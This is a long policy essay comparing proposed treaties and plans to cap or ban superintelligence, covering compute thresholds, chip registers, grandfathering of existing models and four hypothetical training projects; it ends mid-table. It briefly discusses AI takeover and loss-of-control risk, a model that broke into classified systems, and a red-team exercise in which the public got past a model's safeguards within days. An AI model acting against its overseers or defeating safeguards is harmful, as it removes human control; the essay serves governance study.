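Hausenloy and colleagues designed MAGIC, their joint laboratory, because they thought auditing a finished system was too late. They argue that a system's abilities can grow rapidly during training, so somebody has to monitor training constantly and be able to stop it. They compare this early control to the treatment of biological weapons, which governments control without waiting for anyone to make them.

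MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If this worked, the laboratory would slowly move on to more capable models; otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence or a scientific breakthrough. The first products would be specialised scientific tools, like AlphaFold, for work such as medical research. Sharing the results with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would divide the profits fairly.

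The main advantage is that the laboratory would have no competitors. In *Taking control*, Miotti argues that the cap on everyone else would let MAGIC study how to control powerful AI without getting drawn into a race. Companies often say they would like to go more slowly but cannot, because others would overtake them. A single project could spend as much time on safety as its members wanted. By joining, countries with no frontier company of their own would also gain a say in how the technology develops and a share of the results.

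Critics answer that international ownership does not make an uncontrollable system controllable. The compute cap exists because nobody knows how to build systems above it safely, and that includes an international laboratory as much as OpenAI. The critics argue that if exceeding the cap is safe, countries will want to do so for their own important projects, and if it is unsafe, the laboratory should not do so either. They also expect a ban without exceptions to be easier to defend in public than one that exempts a chosen few.

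The dilemma leaves out work that is safe when done slowly and carefully but dangerous when rivals rush it. Research on deadly viruses is like this, which is why governments confine it to special laboratories. Systems slightly beyond today's frontier may well be similar. Superintelligence may not be, because a single mistake could be irreversible however patiently people work. The argument for a laboratory therefore weakens as its models become more capable.

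This is a good reason to give the laboratory a limit of its own, as TAISC and the CIGI convention do. Scholefield and colleagues say that TAISC's Joint AI Safety Laboratory could use up to 250 times as much training compute as anyone else. MAGIC has no such limit, only a promise to stop when it cannot prove that a model is safe, and members who had paid for the laboratory in the hope of new medicines might press it to continue.

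### What a laboratory could leak

MAGIC's discoveries could also be dangerous outside the laboratory. For example, its researchers might find a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller neural network. That would make their own work safer, because a smaller network is easier to understand. But someone who stole the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable.

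Hausenloy and colleagues would keep the laboratory's computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their private lives. They would also bar scientists who leave from working on similar projects elsewhere. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. This is a poor example because Soviet spies got into that project and passed on the bomb's design.

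Secrecy would also reduce what members get from the laboratory. It would vet its research before sharing it even with their scientists, and many countries might have no one working on the most advanced projects. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single centre might innovate more slowly than many competing groups. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, although each additional site would make leaks more likely.

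In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, asked how anybody could prove that superintelligence was safe without building it first. If ending the ban depended on such a proof, there would have to be an official place to build superintelligence, run by governments that already have armies and police.

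Researchers might learn much about safety from weaker systems or from theory, so the proof need not require a complete superintelligence. But Ball is right that a temporary ban and a joint laboratory are more similar than they look. Scher and colleagues, who reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt, list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for ending the halt. Hausenloy and colleagues would open the laboratory at the start, whereas the MIRI agreement would delay it until researchers had spent years solving the control problem.

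### The dispute over a ban in 2026

The idea of banning superintelligence reached legislatures in 2026. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and Britain to ban it. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

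*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in *Time* the day before, urged governments to act at once rather than wait for "another warning shot". *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) had made the case in more detail in June.

Miotti first discusses control, arguing that developers do not know how the systems they train work inside. The essay cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens in an AI model. Even if a scientist found a way to control superintelligence, another company could rush ahead without using it.

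Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban. Almost all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Countries that joined the ban could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

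As algorithms and chips improve, a superintelligence project may become too small to detect, possibly within a few years. A ban that governments could enforce today might then be unenforceable, even against terrorist groups.

Miotti cites Mythos as a warning. Anthropic withheld this model from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. The essay quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of new models and later with export controls. Miotti considers these inadequate because they treat AI as a weapon that people will always control. The incident is strong evidence that existing models can do serious damage, but weaker evidence about superintelligence because it does not show that Mythos acted against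 its operators' wishes.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also argues for a ban. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, he compares AI with the first nuclear test. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated the risk, found it extremely small and went ahead. Browne writes that leading AI scientists have made no such finding and see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home, then gather other countries behind a global ban.

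The comparison is a good argument about the burden of proof, because physicists could check their fear against known equations, while nobody has an equation for how a superintelligence would behave. But that also means nobody can show how likely the catastrophe is.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that such bans are premature. If superintelligence is far off, or depends on methods that nobody has invented, a ban written now could restrict useful research and miss the real danger. Scher and colleagues accept part of this, warning that their agreement would not hold up if a new kind of AI needed much less computation. But they argue against waiting, because it would let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. LeCun's objection is stronger against a detailed list of forbidden techniques than against a limit on the size of training runs, which governments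 could later raise.

Satellite images and chip sales can show how large a project is, but not whether it will produce something more intelligent than people. If a law prohibited only superintelligence, a developer could keep scaling up until somebody proved that it had gone too far. To be enforceable in time, a ban needs a clear limit well below superintelligence, and most of the argument is then about where to set it.

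Some people who fear superintelligence would rather slow it down than ban it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who earlier co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how superintelligence might arrive. The six want its development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year, so that society has time to prepare and solve the safety problems.

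### How would a ban end?

People who prefer a slow, supervised build-up often complain that the MIRI agreement has no exit plan. They think that, besides time, safety research needs money, computing power, and capable models to experiment on and use as research assistants. The agreement would restrict most of these, so the world might end a long halt knowing little more about how to control powerful AI. Or the halt might collapse before anyone had made good use of it.

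Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that could relax the rules when researchers produced convincing safety cases. Researchers who needed a larger experiment could ask it for permission. Defenders add that any more detailed plan would be guesswork, and that people will know more in the future. The critics can answer that once the body starts approving larger models, the halt has become the supervised build-up they wanted from the beginning.

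The complaint is only partly fair, because Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Besides a monitored global project, these may include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, established agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But the proposal includes no way to decide whether these conditions have been met. It also gives little weight to the critics' main hope, that AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough to do it.

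*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) draws on earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved. Their exit clauses mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave. Any member of the Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their cap, could end it for everybody after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, as Japan did.

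Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without an exit clause normally ends only if all its members agree, and a member may withdraw alone only if the treaty's nature or its drafters' intentions imply that right. A government that changed its mind about AI but could not leave would be more tempted to cheat.

Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap by four standards. Accuracy means that a condition reflects the real level of risk. Sovereignty means that governments stay free to change their minds. Verifiability means that everybody can tell whether the world has met the condition. The columns follow Finke's ranking of the standards.

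| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

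A global AI project does badly on sovereignty because it could become more powerful than any one member. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the cap in force by staying out.

Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition with high accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to break a model's safeguards, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty relying on the first result would have relaxed its cap too early.

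Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the members would have to accept them. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

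Unlike the MIRI agreement, this plan would set a deadline for the exit and put someone in charge of designing it. But Finke does not say what happens if the members fail to agree even on an extension. If the treaty then expired, a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposal for five years while its companies prepared. Under RT-4 and the MIRI agreement, the ban instead continues until governments agree to relax it. The United States or China could therefore keep the MIRI agreement's ban in force indefinitely, even if nearly everyone else thought the danger had passed.

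Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Anyone who shares that view should want the limits to continue by default. The treaty could renew automatically every two years unless a large majority voted to end it, so that no single country could prevent it from ending.

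## What happens to models and chips that already exist?

Grandfathering lets whatever existed before a rule took effect continue under the old terms. A blueprint can grandfather existing models explicitly, with a transition rule, or in effect, by setting its cap above all of them.

The owner of an old model can run it, fine-tune it, distill it or publish its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Running the model leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them through further training, and distilling uses the model's answers to train a new model. Publishing the weights lets anyone else do the other three. A blanket exemption for old models would permit all four, including fine-tuning and distilling, which create new systems.

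| Blueprint | Running | Fine-tuning | Distilling | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Allowed | Free up to 10^22 FLOP, with approval up to 10^23, forbidden above | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Aguirre–FLI scheme (March 2025) | Forbidden above the caps; a safety case in the higher tiers | Adds to the old model's compute | The new model inherits the old one's compute | No exemption from the safety rules |
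| ControlAI plan (licensing brief) | No transition rule | Application licence, if the old model counts as licensed | Banned, on a literal reading | Not mentioned |

### A cap above everything in use

When Aguirre proposed a training cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no existing model exceeded it, so no company would have had to give up a product to accept it. The pause Aguirre suggests as a first step also applies only to new training runs.

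This protection won't last if companies pass the cap before governments adopt it. The cap limits the total compute that goes into any model output, so it covers running a model as well as training one, and it makes no exception for existing models. If a company finished training a model with 1.5×10^27 FLOP in 2027 and governments adopted the cap in 2028, the company would have to switch the model off.

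The same problem would arise whenever the international agency lowered the cap to offset better algorithms. A cut to 10^26 FLOP would outlaw a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP that had been legal the day before. The original cap took nothing away from companies, but each reduction could remove products that people relied on, so companies and their customers would have good reason to resist it.

Fine-tuning can also put an old model over the compute limit. If a model took 9.9×10^26 FLOP to train and a company fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25, the total is 1.01×10^27 and the resulting model is illegal.

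The scheme's lower tiers could affect existing products much sooner. Claude Fable 5.2 probably belongs in RT-3, where release requires a safety case, and Aguirre's table doesn't exempt systems already on sale. It would be too late for a regulator to require approval before training, but the regulator could still require the safety case. I doubt any developer can write an adequate one yet, so the scheme might force leading products off the market even though its compute cap doesn't affect them.

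### Caps below models in use

Dozens of models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP when Scher and colleagues proposed it as a cap, so their proposal had to deal with existing models. Miotti's compute-cap treaty and MAGIC use the same figure, and TAISC's laboratory has a monopoly above 10^23 FLOP, so governments that started from any of these drafts would also have to decide what to do with old models.

Under the MIRI agreement, companies could keep running old models, such as existing versions of ChatGPT, but could change them only a little. The agreement treats any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP. That cap is 2 percent of the compute OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24 FLOP), and 0.1 percent of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. This much training should be enough to adapt a model to a particular job, but not to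 repeat much of its original training.

The limit applies to each training run, and the definitions don't specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If each run counts separately, a developer could put an old model through a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, almost 10^24 in total, without needing approval for any of them. Counting all the training a model had received since the agreement took effect would close this gap.

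The agreement lets old, oversized models stay in service, whereas its precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty, required navies to scrap old ships.

Existing models could become much more capable without any change to their weights if users find better ways to prompt them. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for this, but it can demand tests only of models that developers train or modify under the agreement.

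The related treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same two caps, but it lets a developer start a monitored training run if the international agency doesn't respond to the request within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes. Under the MIRI agreement, training can't start until the agency answers.

ControlAI's brief has no rule for models that predate it. Its application licence is for firms that build on a licensed model. An old model would have no licence, so a firm that wanted to adapt one could not tell how to do so legally. The brief's bans on certain abilities have no starting date, so the regulator could order the deletion of an old model that had a forbidden ability on the first day of the regime.

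### The European transition rule

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, which is already law, providers of general-purpose models have until 2 August 2027 to comply if their models were on the market before 2 August 2025. Providers of newer models get no such delay.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The amended text keeps the 2 August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models, and the European Commission gives the same date. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

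Older general-purpose models get extra time but no permanent exemption. The Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, more leniently. Those already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Similarly, the MIRI agreement applies its training rules to an old model only when somebody changes it.

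Modified models complicate the European rule. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains that a modified model gets the extra time if both it and the original were on the market before 2 August 2025, and that neither gets it if both came later. Article 111 doesn't mention older models modified after that date, so whether they get the extra time depends on whether they count as new models. An international treaty would need a clear rule for this case, because people keep modifying old models that they can download.

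A delay also works better for the European duties than it would for a compute cap. A company can use two extra years to write missing documentation, but it can't reduce the compute that went into a finished model, so under a cap the delay would only postpone the model's shutdown.

### Chips and data centres

Existing chips need separate rules because the same chip can run an old model or train a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They are responding to people who expect existing chips to stop mattering because new ones will quickly outnumber them.

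Under the MIRI agreement, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared facility and register its location, chips and connections. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, under inspection. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

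The proposal's own timetable suggests that 120 days is too short. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s, by day 10 at those with more than 1,000 and by day 100 at those with more than 100. The smallest clusters, with 16 to 100 H100s, would take two years. Two years is more believable than 120 days, partly because many chips are missing from official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

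Once inspectors had found the chips, they would have to make sure nobody was training a forbidden model on them. One method is to slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model. If the technical body could not verify what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. Old models could therefore run only on chips that inspectors could check. A country that withdrew from the agreement would have to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.

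Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the existing chips. If governments closed the factories too, a country that decided to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to replace them, which would give others time to intervene. But the world would lose most of the benefit of its existing models, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring is good enough to make this sacrifice unnecessary.

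Aguirre would rely more on software updates to existing chips, until companies replaced them with chips that have the controls built in. One possible function is to check where a chip is. A station sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Other functions could restrict which other chips a chip may connect to.

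Owners might refuse the update this plan depends on. Scher and colleagues add that a determined government could probably defeat the security of current chips. They propose bundling location tracking with security patches, which might persuade individuals but not a state with a secret project. If inspectors already knew where the chips were, engineers might be able to fit sturdier controls to them within one or two years. A register is therefore useful even to governments that would prefer to control chips remotely.

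In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global register and chips with tamper-proof limits on computation. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes. One co-author belongs to PauseAI.

ControlAI's compute licence would apply to data centres capable of more than 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. The brief doesn't specify whether an existing data centre could keep operating while its application was pending. On a literal reading, every data centre above the threshold would be breaking the law on the day it took effect, so a legislature would have to add a grace period.

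### Weights already copied worldwide

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times MIRI's cap. No government could find and delete every copy. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using such models, but think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

Scher and colleagues' own figures make this doubtful. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the main cap, but the cap on modifying an old model is ten times lower, so the same cluster could reach it in 73 days. A group with a downloaded model and about $500,000 worth of chips could break the rule in under three months without appearing in any register. They mention a possible reduction of the limit to 8 H100s, but that would only double the time.

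Aguirre would not exempt open weights, and advises regulators to assume that even closed models will spread unless their security is very good. But the compute caps apply to companies that create or host models, not to end users. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is both a host and an end user, so it isn't clear whether the caps would apply.

Governments could still ban websites from distributing a model above the cap and cloud companies from running it. This would stop most businesses from using the model, but would do little about a criminal who already had a copy. A rule against publishing weights is much more useful if it is in place before they are published. The MIRI agreement doesn't mention such a rule, which is a serious omission because a company could release an old model's weights after the agreement took effect, and nobody could then take them back.

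### Models that companies have not released

A company may also withhold a finished model or give only a few customers access to it. Miotti's example is Mythos, which Anthropic kept from wide release in April 2026.

Whether an unreleased model counts as old depends on the date a law uses. The European transition rule uses the date a model reached the market, so an unreleased model gets no extra time to comply. The MIRI agreement uses the date the model was created, so an unreleased model would have the same status as a chatbot already in public use, and its owner could keep running it. Since nobody else could train a rival, the owner might keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted.

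The agreement forbids anyone to deploy superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. But a model could be very dangerous without meeting that definition. The ban on certain research would also apply to work done with existing models. The agreement requires a register of chips but not of finished models, although operators might have to declare what their chips were running.

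Scher and colleagues based the exemption on the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. A more dangerous model would need controls on its use, and they warn that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Governments would therefore have to examine any unreleased models before they could safely adopt the exemption. Governments could require companies to declare every model above the cap, released or not, and to pass tests before using it further.

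ControlAI's bans would cover an unreleased model with a forbidden ability, whatever its age. But the regulator would first have to learn that the model existed, and the brief doesn't require companies to declare old models.

### Should old models be exempt?

The best reason for an exemption is that people depend on existing models. A hospital or a software firm may have built its work around one, and switching it off could do immediate harm. An exemption also avoids an unenforceable ban on open models. And it would make a treaty easier to accept, since companies would keep the products they had paid for and countries that joined could keep using their chips.

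But a model finished a day before the deadline is no safer than the same model finished a day after it. Exempting existing models also encourages companies to train one last, very large model while governments negotiate. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. At the same speed it would reach 10^27 in about 116 days, and the exemption would then cover the resulting model.

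Governments could reduce this incentive by exempting only models that existed before the negotiations began. Aguirre's plan has a similar advantage, because the American pause on new runs above the cap would come before the treaty. But the pause would not bind a Chinese company that didn't operate in the United States or use American-made chips. The European rule gave companies much less reason to rush, because those that beat the deadline gained at most two years.

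Exemptions also matter more under a strict treaty. If companies can keep releasing better models, customers will soon abandon most of the old ones. But under a decades-long halt, the exempt models might remain the most capable in the world, and anyone who wanted powerful AI, for good or bad purposes, would use them.

If hospitals and firms already rely on a model, that is a strong argument for letting it keep running. It doesn't justify publishing the model's weights or exempting a more powerful model that no customer has used.

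## How would each scheme treat the same four projects?

Applying several blueprints to the same projects shows which blueprints are stricter, and on which points. In each of the four hypothetical projects below, a private company in a participating country starts training a model after the rules take effect, so exemptions for earlier models don't apply.

- The protein model designs proteins for drug research, better than any chemist, and does nothing else. It takes 5×10^22 FLOP.
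- The open model is a general language model about as capable as o3, and anyone can download its weights. It takes 5×10^24 FLOP.
- The agent is a commercial product that writes software and does office work alone for a day at a time. It takes 8×10^25 FLOP.
- The giant model is a general model that takes 2×10^27 FLOP. Nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do.

In the table, "licensed" means that an authority can refuse permission before training. A question mark means that the text leaves the outcome undecided.

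| Scheme | Protein model (5×10^22) | Open model (5×10^24) | Agent (8×10^25) | Giant model (2×10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, compute-cap treaty | Regulated, perhaps licensed (?) | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| TAISC | Free | Reserved | Banned | Banned |
| ControlAI plan (licensing brief) | No training licence, but needs a safety case | No training licence, but needs a safety case | Licensed or banned (?) | Licensed or banned (?) |
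| Aguirre–FLI scheme | Free to train; audit before release in the February version | Registered (February) or licensed (March) | Licensed | Banned |
| Conditional treaty | Probably free (?) | Free or audited (?) | Probably audited (?) | Audited |
| MIRI agreement | Licensed and monitored, unless exempt | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The TAISC row follows the account by Scholefield and colleagues, which gives the treaty's two compute thresholds but mentions no exemptions.

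### Exemptions for narrow systems

The most surprising result in the table is probably how the MIRI agreement treats the protein model. A Danish drug company would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at its data centre, to train a model that can only design proteins.

The agreement's technical body may exempt activities such as medical technology, and MIRI's summary mentions specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. Under an exemption, the authority can presume approval or let a run exceed 10^24 FLOP. But the head of the technical body must first deem the activity safe, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. Officials could reasonably hesitate, since a system that designs medicines may also be able to design toxins. The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires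 a two-thirds vote instead, so on a council of three or more members one hostile government could not block the exemption alone.

An exempt company might still be unable to use a new method, because the text by Scher and colleagues allows only approved techniques in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and Article IV doesn't specify whether an exemption lifts that restriction. A company could also be tempted to skip the procedure, because a cluster of 16 H100s is just small enough to escape monitoring and, on the text's assumptions about chip speed, would finish the protein model in about five weeks.

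Miotti's compute-cap treaty has no exemption for narrow systems. Its definition of AI covers any program that improves by learning from data, and the protein model exceeds the lower threshold by a factor of 50. The duties also apply to everyone who uses the model, so a hospital that ran it would have to show that it followed the safeguards. Article XI lets governments add their own rules but not remove any of the treaty's. A government could still require little of the hospital, because the treaty only gives examples of suitable safeguards and leaves the choice to national law. The treaty also doesn't specify whether the developer must show compliance before training, so the cell has a question mark.

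Some harmless research exceeds the treaty's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which is odd given the treaty's purpose. In *Taking control*, Miotti argues that extinction risk comes mainly from scaling up general systems, and that most applied research, such as cancer detection, has nothing to do with scaling.

Under TAISC, the protein model is unrestricted only because it is small. A version four times larger would use 2×10^23 FLOP and fall within the joint laboratory's monopoly. The drug company would have to leave the work to the laboratory unless the treaty exempts narrow systems.

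ControlAI's brief is ambiguous about narrow systems. It describes the regulator's job as overseeing models above certain compute thresholds "and general intelligence benchmarks". A protein model would fail any test of general intelligence, so under this wording it would need no training licence, however large it was. But the definition of the training licence mentions only compute. The ban on superintelligence is clearer. It covers only systems that surpass people in general tasks, so it would not prohibit a program that is better at chemistry than every human chemist.

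The protein model would still need a safety case, which should be easy to write. Under the brief, a safety case has to explain why the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities, and a program that only answers requests doesn't use them on its own. The main danger is that a customer will ask for a toxin, which the safety case as defined doesn't have to address. Miotti's treaty covers this danger better. It bans "highly dangerous" systems of any size, and its definition of dangerous systems includes those that pose severe risks to global or national security. If the protein model could help someone make a biological weapon, it might move from the regulated tier to the banned one.

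The Aguirre–FLI scheme automatically scores narrow systems lower, so it doesn't need a special exemption for them. The protein model belongs in Risk Tier 1, like AlphaFold. The company can train it freely, but in the Future of Life Institute's version, every country where people can use it must audit it before release. In Aguirre's March version, an official could demand more or nothing, depending on the risk. The compute caps apply to narrow systems too.

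Scholefield and colleagues wrote the Conditional treaty for general-purpose AI, which suggests that it would not regulate the protein model. But its main provision calls for a compute threshold above which "development should be regulated", without limiting this to general models. The AI safety institutes may add other measures to the threshold, so they could exclude narrow systems.

### What a ban means for an open model

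Both Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement ban the open model, but Miotti's ban covers more. Suppose a company in a non-member country trains the model and publishes the weights, and a student in a member country downloads them. Miotti's treaty requires governments to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of such a system, so the student would be breaking the law by keeping the file. The MIRI agreement's training article forbids only training, so the student could run the model on a small number of chips and modify it with less than 10^22 FLOP.

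Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers often train models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Under a literal reading, a run without any 32-bit operations uses no FLOP. A sensible court would convert the figures instead. If a 16-bit operation counts as half a FLOP, the open model comes to 2.5×10^24 FLOP and remains illegal.

Under ControlAI's brief, the same model needs no training licence, because training it takes half the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The authorities would probably still know about the project. Training would take 579 days in a data centre just below the limit for a compute licence, so the company would almost certainly rent a licensed one, whose operator has to check who its customers are. But the regulator couldn't stop the project by refusing a training licence. To stop it, the regulator would have to find that the company lacked a safety case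 or that the model had a forbidden ability.

A firm that adds agent software to the open model needs no application licence, because the model itself was never licensed, but a firm that adds the same software to a larger, licensed model does need one. The brief therefore gives firms a reason to build on models that officials have examined less closely.

In the February version of the Aguirre–FLI scheme, the open model is general and intelligent but not autonomous, so the company only has to register it before training. In the March version, the company needs approval if people could easily make the model autonomous, which they probably could with downloadable weights and freely available agent software. Release would be harder in either version, because national authorities have to approve a system wherever people can use it, and people can use a downloadable model everywhere.

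The Conditional treaty gives no figure for its threshold, so nobody can say whether it covers the open model. Scholefield and colleagues report that proposed treaty thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The open model would face an audit unless the threshold were set at the top of that range.

### The agent and the giant model

Three schemes ban the agent. Under TAISC, even the joint laboratory couldn't build it, because it takes more than three times the laboratory's limit of 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

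The Aguirre–FLI scheme places the agent in Risk Tier 3, so the company must get its safety plan approved before training. The agent would probably not be approved for release, because it would lack an adequate safety case. This makes the scheme stricter than the word "licensed" suggests.

ControlAI would require a training licence for the agent, but might not be able to grant one. The brief bans AI systems that improve other AI systems, and an agent that writes software can presumably fix a training program. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one of its drafters explained that the plan applies this ban only to "found systems", which emerge from mathematical optimisation rather than from code written by people. A commenter replied that this would still include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. All four invented projects are found systems, so this definition exempts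 none of them. If the ban covers the ability to improve AI, the agent is illegal, but if it covers only the act, the company could sell the agent as long as it kept the agent away from AI research.

The agent might also fall outside the Conditional treaty. The institutes would audit it if the treaty's threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not if it were 10^26, the figure in California's SB 53.

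The giant model is above every proposed threshold, but ControlAI's brief and the Conditional treaty could both permit it. The brief sets no compute cap, so the regulator would have to decide on a training licence without knowing whether the finished model would surpass people at general tasks. Scher and colleagues count FLOP to avoid this problem. Under the Conditional treaty, the giant model could go ahead unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The drafters deliberately gave international laboratories no exemption, so a joint project would face the same audits.

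### Why the schemes don't form a ranking

Miotti's treaty is at least as strict as TAISC on all four projects, but it would be less strict on a company training a modest chatbot with 5×10^23 FLOP. Miotti's treaty would regulate that chatbot and the MIRI agreement would require approval, while TAISC would forbid any company to build it. TAISC is the strictest of the six schemes on this chatbot, even though it places no restrictions on the protein model, which is one-tenth the size.

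Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement look almost identical in the table, but neither is stricter in every case. Miotti's treaty regulates a model of 5×10^21 FLOP, which the MIRI agreement leaves unrestricted. For the protein model, the MIRI agreement is probably stricter, because it requires both superpowers to consent. If the company enlarged the protein model to 5×10^24 FLOP, Miotti's treaty would be stricter, because it has no medical exemption, while MIRI's technical body could grant one.

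Whether ControlAI's brief or the Aguirre–FLI scheme is stricter also depends on the project. A small model that is good at improving other AI systems would be illegal under ControlAI's brief, but the Aguirre–FLI scheme would let a company apply to train it. The Aguirre–FLI scheme would not license the giant model, because its RT-4 tier is closed, but ControlAI's regulator might.

### Is it the threshold or the test?

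The MIRI agreement and the Aguirre–FLI scheme treat the agent and the giant model differently before training only because their thresholds differ, so negotiators could remove the difference by agreeing on thresholds. If the MIRI agreement used Aguirre's figures, starting monitoring at 10^25 FLOP and banning training above 10^27, the agent would need approval and the giant model would be illegal, as they are under the Aguirre–FLI scheme.

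The two schemes would still treat the protein model and the open model differently. With the higher figures, the MIRI agreement would restrict neither, while the Aguirre–FLI scheme would require an audit of one before release and registration of the other before training. No choice of threshold would remove this difference, because the Aguirre–FLI scheme relies on a system's characteristics and the MIRI agreement relies mostly on the number of operations.

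Miotti's treaty would still be strict with Aguirre's higher compute thresholds, because it separately bans human-level AI, defined as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The treaty does not define "wide", but in *Taking control*, Miotti counts GPT-4's exam results as human-level performance. By that measure, the agent would very likely be banned, and perhaps the open model too.

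Some differences come from neither the threshold nor the test. *Taking control* makes an exception for MAGIC, so using it in place of the treaty would change all three of Miotti's bans in the table to reserved projects. This would make no difference to a company, but it would matter to a government that hoped to share in the results.

### The same agent on a tenth of the compute

Suppose the company finds a way to train an equally capable agent with a tenth of the compute, 8×10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, it would take about 1.3 years to reach this point and another 1.3 years to cut the compute tenfold again, without making the agent any less useful or dangerous.

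| Scheme | 8×10^25 FLOP | 8×10^24 FLOP | 8×10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
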